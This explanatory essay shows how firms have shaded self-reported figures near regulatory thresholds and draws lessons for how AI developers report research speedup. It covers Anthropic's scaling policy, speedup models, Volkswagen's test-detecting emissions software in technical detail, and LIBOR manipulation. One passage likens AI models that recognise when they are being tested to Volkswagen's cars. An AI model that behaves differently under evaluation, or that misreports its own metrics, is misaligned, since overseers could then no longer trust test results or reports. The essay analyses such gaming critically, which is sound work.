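# How Firms Have Gamed Self-Reported Regulatory Figures, and the Lessons for Reporting AI Research Speedup

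## Self-reported figures, thresholds and AI research speedup

Many rules take effect when a number crosses a threshold, and often the firm bound by the rule also measures the number. Carmakers measure the emissions of their own cars, banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and drug companies report the results of their own trials. More recently, the leading AI developers have set levels of AI-assisted research at which they promise extra precautions, and they also judge whether they have reached those levels.

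Suppose that a duty begins when AI has made research 2 times faster, and such a company honestly estimates that its own speedup is between 1.9 and 2.1. Nobody outside the company has the data to repeat the calculation. The company has to publish something, and it could fairly describe its estimate as "a little under two" or "about two", but only the first description would put it clearly below the threshold.

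*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company announced it had met its twofold threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. None of this shows that Anthropic shaped its figure, but the record of older industries is relevant because firms there faced the same kind of threshold and investigators later found out what some of them had done.

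### Shading and its neighbours

A self-reported metric is a figure that a firm measures, calculates or estimates about itself and gives to an authority or the public. A threshold is a value of a metric at which a duty, restriction or warning takes effect. Shading means choosing among measurements, methods or wordings so that the reported figure falls on the side of the threshold that suits the firm. It may or may not involve a false statement.

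Fraud requires a statement that the firm knows is false. If every calculation inside the company gives 2.4 and the company reports 1.8, that is fraud, and also the crudest kind of shading. If three reasonable calculations give 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 and the company publishes 1.9 because the other two would be awkward, it has shaded the figure even though every word it printed is true. A second company might publish the same 1.9 because it thinks that method is best. It has not shaded its figure, but a reader with only the two reports could not tell which company had.

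Self-reported figures can also be wrong when nobody has a motive to distort them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, as METR researcher Kwa (2026) recalls in a note on Anthropic's productivity. No threshold depended on the result, and nobody gained from the mistake. People are bad at judging their own speed, which matters whenever a speedup figure is based on a staff survey.

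A firm can also stay under a threshold by changing what it actually does. An employer who faces new duties at 50 employees may stop hiring at 49. An AI company might withhold its strongest model from its researchers for a few months so that progress runs at 1.8 times the old rate. The reported figure is then correct, and a regulator might be content, since the threshold may have been meant to slow progress.

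Tuning to a test is harder to classify. The firm changes what is being measured, but only the part that the measurement covers, as when a school drills its pupils on past exam papers. The exam results are accurate and accurately reported, but the drilling has already distorted them as a measure of what the pupils know. An AI company whose speedup figure rests on benchmark scores could lower the figure by leaving out the training that raises those scores, while its models go on helping researchers as much as before. Whether a change is tuning or a real slowdown depends on how much of the company's research it affects. Withholding a model from all research is a real slowdown, but withholding it only from the team whose output is counted is tuning to the test.

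### What a speedup figure measures

"AI has made our research twice as fast" can mean two different things. Labour uplift is how many times more work researchers do with AI help than without it. Progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than at a stated earlier rate, called the baseline. Labour uplift is usually much larger, because researchers' work is only one of the things that improve models. Experiments also need computing power, and models improve when a company trains them with more of it. Readers of Anthropic's policy encountered this ambiguity in early 2026, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that its threshold refers to the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity.

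In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, starts from a doubling of overall progress and asks how much faster researchers must be working to produce it.

Cotra measures capability by "effective compute", the product of training compute and what she calls compute multipliers, meaning better algorithms and architectures that get more out of the same hardware. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, any speedup in effective compute's growth has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms supplied a share *s* of growth before, they must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. That is 3 times as fast if the share was one half, and 2.5 times if it was two thirds. Cotra's own figure is about 2.5 to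 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Then comes the step from algorithms to people. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas relation, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. With labour *L* and experiment compute *X* equally important,

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ *L*^0.5 × *X*^0.5

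If *X* stays on its old path, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. So labour uplift has to be between 4 and 9.

That would be enough to start the doubling, but Cotra argues that it would not sustain it. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new improvement takes more work than the last. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring and by buying more compute. Hiring has not sped up to match, so uplift from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the uplift would need to be roughly tenfold. She calls this number very uncertain and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. That is close to her estimate, but it is a self-report of the kind that misled the developers in METR's trial. Tenfold uplift in her sense means that every researcher gets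 ten days of work out of each calendar day, which is stronger than having ten times the headcount.

The result assumes that training compute did not speed up, that labour and experiment compute matter equally, that the Cobb-Douglas form holds under conditions far from those of the past, and that ideas get harder to find at a meaningful rate. Other assumptions are also reasonable. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speedup is labour uplift to the power 0.55 times the increase in compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a twofold speedup then needs a labour uplift of only about 3.5. The exponents are nearly the same as Cotra's, so most of the gap between the two estimates comes from her first step, which treats growth in training compute as a part of progress that AI does not speed up, and from her allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

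In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, which Kwa cites, the median respondent reported a fourfold uplift in output. Under Greenblatt's exponents, that gives a progress speedup of 2.1. Under the first two steps of Cotra's calculation, it gives between 1.5 and 1.7, depending on the share of past growth that came from algorithms. The same survey answer can therefore fall above or below a twofold threshold, depending on which of these two respectable models the company uses.

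### Where the companies have drawn the line

Anthropic set out its threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. The company will count its threshold for automated research as met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

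- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. It compares that rate both with the one it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without them, where "extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, and not to more staff, more compute or general productivity, so that if the trend continues, still greater acceleration seems likely.

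A footnote in the policy defines doubling as two years of baseline progress in one year. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain in effective compute, then a doubled year brings a gain of about 81-fold. With compute still tripling, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, as in the first step of Cotra's calculation. The changelog adds that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it thought that progress would be dramatically slower still without AI.

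This definition is careful, but it still leaves a lot to the company's judgement. "Expect" covers forecasts. Nobody can observe the rate that would have held without AI. "Significant", "plausible" and "substantially" have no numbers attached. Anthropic wrote in the same changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which seems right and is hardly a sign of bad faith.

Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy pairs the threshold with plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems, check Claude's behaviour systematically, and test the company's safeguards with stronger internal attacks. A firmer duty applies when a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits information that matters: at least one outside reviewer must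 see a nearly unredacted report and publish a commentary. The only commitments to delay are in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic has a model past the threshold, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make that argument, it commits to matching their precautions, with delay if necessary. Anthropic recommends tougher measures for the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

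OpenAI set different thresholds in the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. That threshold is based on labour uplift. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research, and one sign of it is based on progress, namely a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. These definitions belong to the 2025 version. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework was being rewritten in August 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 wording, has one level for models whose use makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and another for models that could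 fully automate the work of any Google team engaged in improving AI, at comparable cost. The same company, with the same researchers, models and data, could therefore pass one developer's threshold and remain well short of another's.

### When shading pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they gain against the punishment and the odds of getting caught. The same reasoning gives a simple condition for shading. It pays when

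*G* > *p* × *F* + *C*

where *G* is the gain from staying under the threshold, *p* the chance of detection, *F* the penalty on detection (lost reputation included), and *C* the cost of the shading itself, such as staff time and quarrels with colleagues who object.

In an invented example, crossing the threshold would delay a product by a month and cost the firm $200 million. Shading the figure to avoid this costs $20 million and carries a 10% chance of detection, with a penalty of $500 million. The expected penalty is therefore $50 million, so the firm expects to spend $70 million to save $200 million. To make shading unprofitable, an authority would have to raise the chance of detection above 36% or the penalty above $1.8 billion, with the other unchanged.

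Even when the condition holds, a firm may not game its figure, since many firms forgo things that would benefit them. The condition also depends on *G*, which may not be large for a speedup threshold. Anthropic's policy forces little on the company at the moment of crossing, so the direct gain from staying under may be modest unless the lead-company clause applies or a law attaches further duties. *G* can even be negative, because a company that wants investors to see it as the front-runner may prefer a high speedup figure to a low one.

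Measurement error changes this calculation more than anything else. The firm in the example above had to say something false, but if several defensible methods give different answers, it only has to pick one. An outsider who suspects the choice can prove little, so *p* falls. A firm that can defend its method in public risks embarrassment rather than prosecution, so *F* falls too. With a 5% chance of detection, a penalty of $100 million and a cost of $5 million, the right-hand side shrinks to $10 million, while the gain is still $200 million.

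A company whose true speedup is slightly above a threshold of 2 can often find a method that puts it below. If the true speedup is 2.1 and each method has a standard error of 0.3, any one estimate has a 37% chance of coming out below 2. If the company runs five independent estimates, the chance that at least one does so is 90%. For a true speedup of 2.5, it is still 22%. With a standard error of 0.1, that 22% falls almost to zero, but a company at 2.1 that ran five estimates would still get at least one below 2 more often than not. Real methods share data and assumptions, so they are not fully independent and the actual chances would be lower. A standard error of 0.3 is plausible, though. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with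 a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which corresponds to a standard error of about a third.

The choice of method moved METR's figure even further than sampling error did. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR had no stake in a low number, yet it wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's "about twice as fast" into a speedup of 1.7 due to AI alone. Both numbers are legitimate, but the first measures the total speedup and the second only AI's share. Anthropic's threshold is worded in terms of the total, with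 AI as a plausible and substantial cause. If a company with this threshold reported only the 1.7, the figure would be true but would not be the one the threshold depends on.

Adjustments to the raw data offer the same freedom. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else, and gets a labour uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The result changes little if coding and other work are closer complements or closer substitutes than the basic formula assumes. But AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes a middle value of 1.83, which cuts the eightfold increase to about 4.4. After also allowing for AI speeding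 up routine code more than critical code, Kwa gets an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. This is labour uplift, so it does not bear directly on Anthropic's threshold. Kwa calls the middle value "sketchy" and still thinks the true uplift is probably above 2. An author with a reason to prefer the lower range could have reported it without those reservations and defended every step.

A company can also report more than one kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents separate measures of agent use, researchers' time, lines of code, experiments and scores on a capability index. Publishing all the measures together helps protect against shading because readers can see where they disagree. A company that kept all of them but published only the lowest would be shading its report.

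Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. This tends to happen when a threshold is attached to a self-reported figure. For example, lines of code may track research output fairly well while nobody cares about the count, but much less well once a duty depends on it.

Bunching is an excess of reported values just on the favourable side of a threshold. It arises because small shifts are easier to make than large ones. If the threshold is 2, a firm at 2.1 can get below it by changing its method, whereas a firm at 3 would probably have to falsify its data, which more people would know about and which would be much more likely to be detected. So if many firms shade their figures, a chart of their reports shows a heap just below 2 and a gap just above it. The heap suggests shading but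 does not prove it, because employers who really do stop hiring at 49 employees produce the same shape. The pattern is also visible only with a large number of reports. A handful of companies estimate their own research speedup, and Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so there are far too few figures for a chart of this kind.

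## How Volkswagen's cars performed differently under test

Test-specific behaviour is an extreme form of tuning to a test, in which a product works one way during the test and another way the rest of the time. The laboratory and the firm both report the result correctly, but it does not describe the product in normal use. The best-documented example is the software in Volkswagen diesel vehicles that ran the emission controls properly during the official test and weakened them on the road. About 11 million vehicles had this software, some 590,000 of them in the United States. US law calls such a design element a defeat device.

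### A published test and a duty to declare

To sell a model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model year. The application includes results from the official emissions test, in which the car follows a prescribed second-by-second speed profile on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The main test cycle, FTP-75, simulates city driving with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. The speed profile is public, so any laboratory can repeat the test, every manufacturer faces the same one, and engineers can know in advance how fast the car will be going at each second.

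Manufacturers do most of the emissions testing. They must also retest cars themselves after production, and the EPA tests only a few dozen more a year at its own laboratory, according to Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress. Neither set of tests found a problem with Volkswagen's diesels. Yacobucci adds that the European system, which relied more on government testing before sale, also missed the software. Independent testing was not enough to catch it, because a government laboratory that ran the same cycle on the same rollers got the same clean result.

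As a second safeguard, the law requires manufacturers to describe and justify each auxiliary emission control device in their applications. Such a device is any design element that senses something like temperature, speed or engine revolutions in order to change how the emission controls work. Most cars have them, and many are legitimate, such as those that give the engine more power on a steep climb. The EPA treats one as a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. There are exceptions if the official test substantially includes those conditions, if the device protects the car from damage or accident, or if it does no more than starting the engine requires. Scientific American's *What's Behind VW's Downfall and Secretive Emissions Deals* reports that manufacturers negotiate over these devices in secret because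 a favourable deal gives them an advantage over competitors. Volkswagen left the relevant devices out of its applications.

### What the controls cost

From the 2007 model year, the United States cut the amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx, a main ingredient of smog) that passenger cars could emit by over 90%. Diesel engines produce more NOx than petrol engines, and the ways of reducing it have drawbacks that drivers notice. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that catches it. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. A NOx trap, which stores the gas in a catalyst, fills up within minutes, and the engine has to burn extra fuel to clean it. Spraying a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust works better, but it requires either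 a larger tank, which leaves less room in the boot, or more frequent refills.

In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised by about 2006 that they could not design a diesel to both meet the new limits and attract enough American buyers. Its engineers borrowed the idea of two-mode software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. Some of them objected that autumn and took the matter to the head of engine development, who decided to go ahead and told those at the meeting, in substance, not to get caught.

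Yacobucci points out that a BMW diesel met the American limits in independent road tests, so technology apparently did not force Volkswagen's choice. That is broadly right, although the third car in those tests, evidently the BMW, went far over the limit on mountain roads. Clean diesel was feasible in ordinary driving, but it was more expensive or less convenient than the cars Volkswagen wanted to sell.

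### How the software recognised a test

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed account of the software. The paper examines the engine controller, a small computer made by the supplier Bosch that reads the car's sensors and controls functions such as fuel injection and exhaust recirculation. Bosch wrote the code, and each carmaker adjusted it by setting numerical constants.

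One block of the code computed what the documentation called the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. The name suggests engine noise, and the condition first served to alter fuel injection. In practice its value was 1 when the car might be undergoing a test and 0 when it was not. In the version that Contag and colleagues describe most fully, it worked as follows:

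1. When the engine started, the controller set the condition to 1 if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Nearly every trip met these requirements, so the car normally began in test mode.
2. The controller then tracked the time since the car had first exceeded a set speed, and the distance it had covered.
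3. It compared the two with up to seven stored profiles. Each profile consisted of two curves, giving the shortest and longest distance that a car on a particular official test could have covered by that time.
4. If the car's distance fell outside a profile even once, the controller ruled that profile out for the rest of the trip.
5. Once it had ruled out every profile, it set the condition to 0, and the car switched to its road settings. A count of engine revolutions, or a set time after the driver had first pressed the accelerator far enough, could also end test mode.

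A car that goes straight onto a motorway and covers 10 kilometres in six minutes has travelled about twice as far as it would have on the FTP-75 test cycle, so the software could rule out that test. The method did not need to be very accurate, because a car that stayed in test mode on the road merely ran cleaner than Volkswagen wanted. The more serious error was switching to road mode in the laboratory, which would have made the car fail the test.

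The condition then selected between two sets of values elsewhere in the controller. In documentation from 2005, it affected only fuel injection and fuel pressure. By 2009, it affected about ten subsystems, including exhaust recirculation and the soot filter. The distance profiles first appeared in 2007, when there were five, and later versions had ten.

Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars, which started in test mode, were staying in it too long and putting more stress on the exhaust system. According to the plea agreement, the engineers made the deception more precise by having cars start in road mode and switch when they recognised a test. They also added a check on the steering wheel, which isn't turned during a dynamometer test. In code that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for over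 a second ruled out certain test profiles. Volkswagen installed the new function in customers' cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

### Tracing it through the firmware

Contag and colleagues got copies of the controllers' software, called firmware images, without needing Volkswagen's cooperation. The copies came from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who modify engines. The enthusiasts also traded Bosch's internal documentation. The researchers could not be certain these documents were authentic, but they confirmed that key parts matched the code.

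The researchers then wrote a program, CurveDiff, that searches a firmware image for code that reads two curves at the same point in time and checks whether a third value lies between them. The program extracts the curves and compares them with the published test cycles. A match is hard to explain innocently, because an engine controller has no ordinary use for the distance profile of an American emissions test.

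The program analysed 924 of 963 images and found a potential defeat device in 406. At least one profile was active in 333 of those, while the other 73 contained the logic but had every profile disabled. In 247 images, the program also confirmed that the condition changed the exhaust recirculation settings. These are counts of software versions rather than cars, so the share of Volkswagen's diesels with a device could differ from the 44% of images. But the images covered eight years and more than a dozen models, which rules out an isolated mistake. The analysis took under two minutes per image on average, at least a hundred times faster than a dynamometer test.

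The program finds only devices built on this principle. Contag and colleagues found a simpler one by hand in the Fiat 500X, made by Fiat Chrysler. The controller for the car's NOx trap had one set of rules for cleaning the trap during "homologation" (official approval) and another for "real driving". The homologation rules could start a cleaning only in the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine started, and only until the car had used 1.3 litres of fuel. After that, the controller cleaned the trap less often. The European test of the time took about 20 minutes, so a simple timer was enough to cover it.

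Fiat Chrysler said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. This could be literally true of a timer, which runs the same way wherever the car is. The timer still makes the car behave differently under test, because nearly all of the test falls inside the clean period and much ordinary driving does not. West Virginia University later tested five other Fiat Chrysler diesels, all Jeep Grand Cherokees or Ram 1500 pickups, in the laboratory and on the road (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*). In 2022 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy over the emissions of these two models and agreed to pay about $300 million.

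### Three cars on the road

The study that exposed Volkswagen was meant to show that diesel cars could be clean. European researchers had found that diesel cars there emitted on average 4 to 7 times the NOx limit on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, expected American diesels to do better because American rules were stricter, and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. John German of the ICCT recalls in University of Michigan LSA's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen* that the choice of cars depended partly on availability. The team had first picked a Mercedes-Benz, but the rental agency sold it before the tests began. The contract for the study was worth about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

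Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes in California: a highway, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. Vehicle A had a NOx trap, and vehicles B and C used urea. None of the cars showed a fault code. The tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered the readings, since emissions are normally highest just after a cold start.

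| Vehicle | NOx on the road, relative to the US limit | NOx in the laboratory (limit about 0.043 g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times | 0.022 g/km |
| B | 5 to 20 times | 0.016 g/km |
| C | at or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | not tested |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed after the scandal broke that Vehicles A and B were Volkswagens. On a dynamometer at the California Air Resources Board, the state's emissions regulator, the same two cars emitted about half the legal limit or less. A broken catalyst would have raised emissions in the laboratory too, so the road figures were hard to dismiss as the result of a fault.

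Thompson and colleagues also drove vehicle B almost 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its nitrogen oxide emissions averaged six times the limit but dropped below it on flat stretches at a steady speed. They drew no conclusion about fraud, and warned that results from three cars did not necessarily apply to diesels in general.

### Eighteen months to an admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. According to the facts the company later accepted in its plea agreement, engineers formed a task force, and supervisors chose to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. A presentation in April set out the fines per car that Volkswagen might face if regulators found the software. In October, employees gave the California regulator false explanations for the results, such as driving patterns and technical problems.

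In December 2014 Volkswagen began a recall that it said would solve the problem. California's regulator obtained some of the recalled cars in May 2015 and tested them again. German recounts that their emissions had fallen but were still above the limit, and that the software still contained the defeat device.

More questions might never have settled the matter, but the regulators could refuse to certify the 2016 models, and they threatened to do so. On August 18, 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment at the next meeting with the California regulator. The next day, an employee ignored the instructions and told officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on September 3, and the EPA published its notice of violation on September 18. During these weeks, about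 40 people at Volkswagen and Audi destroyed thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

The cheating in Audi's larger 3-litre engines took longer to come out. When the California regulator asked in March 2015 whether these engines had the same problem, Audi employees said no, and the regulator approved the cars the next day, relying on that answer. Audi admitted in November that these engines had a defeat device too. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their emissions at up to nine times the limit, compared with up to 40 times for the 2-litre cars.

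### The hard case of thermal windows

Volkswagen's original software checked whether the car was being tested, and its makers knew why it did so. Software is harder to judge when it responds to a real physical condition and has an engineering purpose, but happens to work best under test conditions.

In an early example, General Motors built Cadillacs between 1991 and 1995 with a controller that made the fuel mixture richer when the air conditioning was on. This cured a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Official tests at the time missed the excess because they were run with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

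The larger dispute is about "thermal windows". The software that Volkswagen installed to replace its defeat device in Europe had one. It kept NOx within the limits only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C, and outside that range it gradually cut exhaust recirculation to zero. Germany's vehicle authority approved the update. Carmakers argue that recirculation in cold air clogs and damages engine parts, which is a real concern. But European laboratory tests ran at 20 to 30 °C, inside the window, while much of Europe is colder than 15 °C for a good part of the year.

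In July 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that software that reduces emission control outside a window of 15 to 33 °C is in principle a prohibited defeat device, because temperatures below 15 °C are normal in the EU (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control*, 2022). Protecting parts from clogging and ageing does not justify it. An exception is possible if the software is strictly necessary to prevent immediate damage or an accident that would endanger people in the car, and if no other technical solution existed when the authorities approved it. Even then, the software is illegal if it would operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions. The court left national judges to apply these tests to particular cars. Insurance Journal's *VW Sees EU Top Court Ruling Against Its Emissions Software as Confirmation*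 (2022) reported that Volkswagen said the ruling confirmed its software was legal, presumably because it believed its cars qualified for the exception. In March 2023 the court added that buyers must be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer if such a device has caused them a loss.

The court considers whether the controls work in normal use and, if they do not, whether there is a good enough reason. It does not need to establish intent. This also seems the better way to define test-specific behaviour, because an outsider can compare where a product performs well with where people use it, but can rarely prove what an engineer was thinking. However, the definition also covers some firms that acted in good faith.

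### Penalties and road tests

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of earlier settlements worth $14.7 billion and $1 billion. These total $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each affected car in the United States. IAV, an engineering company that helped develop the software, agreed to pay another $35 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*. By July 2022 the scandal had cost Volkswagen more than €32 billion worldwide in refits, fines and legal costs.

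In 2017 a US court sentenced the Volkswagen engineer James Liang to 40 months in prison and the manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and gave two of them prison sentences.

These sums were far larger than the people who approved the software could have expected from earlier cases. The EPA had been catching defeat devices since the 1970s, including one of Volkswagen's in 1973. Honda had paid $267 million in 1998, and a group of truck engine makers had faced about $1 billion in fines and corrective measures. In the condition for shading, *F* probably looked far smaller in 2006 than it turned out to be, and *p* looked small because the official test could not reveal the software.

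Regulators responded mainly by raising *p*. The EPA announced in September 2015 that it would screen cars for defeat devices, and Volkswagen's settlement required it to test its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had been used to catch it. The EU was already planning road tests. Carmakers and others in its working group had supplied much of the data for a study by the ICCT (2014), which covered 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. Since September 2017, new models in the EU have had to pass both road and laboratory tests. The rules at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, and 1.43 times from 2020. Diesels approved under these rules emit far less NOx in traffic than their predecessors did, although lawsuits and bad publicity were also pushing carmakers to cut emissions.

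The allowance above the laboratory limit exists because traffic, hills and weather make road tests hard to repeat. In the study by Thompson and colleagues, vehicle B's laboratory result varied by about 12% between runs (one standard deviation). On the long highway drive its emissions varied by about 80%, partly because they really did change with the terrain. A measurement that variable can identify a car emitting 15 times the limit, but not one emitting 10% over it. Road tests also restrict temperature and driving style, and a carmaker could again tune its software to those restrictions.

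A speedup report can have the same fault without any software, though AI models that recognise when they are being tested are a closer parallel to Volkswagen's cars. Suppose a company runs a careful trial of labour uplift, but only with a team that works on old, unfamiliar code, or on tasks that AI handles badly, or in weeks when computing power is short and the best model is unavailable. The result may be accurate for the trial, but it would be too low for the company as a whole, and so would any progress speedup calculated from it. The company may have had an innocent reason, such as which team had time to take part. A reviewer can still ask, as the EU court did, whether the test conditions were normal, and can check other teams, tasks and weeks without notice. Such spot checks would probably reveal a study that reported 1.2 when the true uplift was 4. They would be much less useful close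 to a threshold, where ordinary differences between teams and weeks could hide a small understatement.

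## How banks submitted LIBOR estimates that nobody could check

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a family of interest rates, updated every business day, that were supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from each other without collateral. Each rate was an average of banks' own estimates of what a loan would cost them. This made LIBOR much harder for outsiders to check than a Volkswagen's emissions on the road, which they could measure with portable equipment. Lenders and investors around the world used LIBOR to set payments on mortgages, company loans and other contracts. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) put the value of these contracts at $300 trillion or more.

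A judgement-based submission is a firm's answer to a hypothetical question, such as what interest rate a bank would have paid on a loan it never took out. An auditor can check the rate on a real loan by looking up the loan, but can only ask the bank how it arrived at a hypothetical rate.

### The question and the average

The British Bankers' Association (BBA), the trade body that ran LIBOR, chose a panel of banks for each currency. From 1998, the BBA asked each bank what rate it could borrow at if it sought offers from other banks just before 11:00 a.m. London time and accepted one for a loan of reasonable size. Barclays submitted 150 figures a day, covering ten currencies and 15 loan lengths from overnight to one year. For many of these figures, it had taken no such loan that morning.

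Until February 2011, 16 banks submitted rates for US dollars. The data company Thomson Reuters put the 16 figures in order, discarded the four lowest and the four highest, and averaged the rest:

LIBOR = (*x*₅ + *x*₆ + … + *x*₁₂) / 8

where *x*₁ is the lowest submission and *x*₁₆ the highest.

Suppose the honest answers are 5.30%, 5.31%, 5.32% and so on up to 5.45%. The middle eight run from 5.34% to 5.41%, so LIBOR, their average, is 5.375%. The bank at 5.41% wants a lower rate and submits 5.20% instead. Thomson Reuters discards this figure as one of the four lowest, but the previously discarded 5.33% now counts in its place. LIBOR falls by (5.41 − 5.33) / 8 = 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. Submitting 5.33% would have had the same effect, and submitting 4% would not have lowered LIBOR any further.

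Discarding the extremes therefore limits how far one bank can move the rate but does not stop the bank from moving it, and it works less well against a group. The table shows what happens if the banks with the highest honest answers all submit 5.20% instead.

| Banks submitting 5.20% | LIBOR | Fall in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.375% | – |
| 1 | 5.365% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.355% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5.335% | 4.0 |
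| 5 | 5.314% | 6.1 |

If five banks submit false figures, only four can be discarded, so one enters the average. With five or more, the size of the lie also affects LIBOR. If the five submitted 4.20%, LIBOR would fall by 18.6 basis points.

Even a one-basis-point change in LIBOR could be worth a lot to a bank's traders. The *Final Notice* (2012) on Barclays from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, quotes a dollar trader who wrote on Friday, March 10, 2006 that his desk had about 80 billion depending on Monday's three-month rate. One basis point on $80 billion over three months is $2 million. That Monday, the employee who made the submission told another trader that he was going for 4.90%, "altho 91 is what I should be posting". If Barclays was among the middle eight either way, the lower submission reduced LIBOR by an eighth of a basis point, worth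 about $250,000 to the desk.

### Profit in either direction, reputation in one

The traders at Barclays traded derivatives whose payments rose or fell with LIBOR. Their positions determined whether they gained from a high rate or a low one, so their requests changed from day to day. Sometimes they wanted a high rate for one loan length and a low rate for another.

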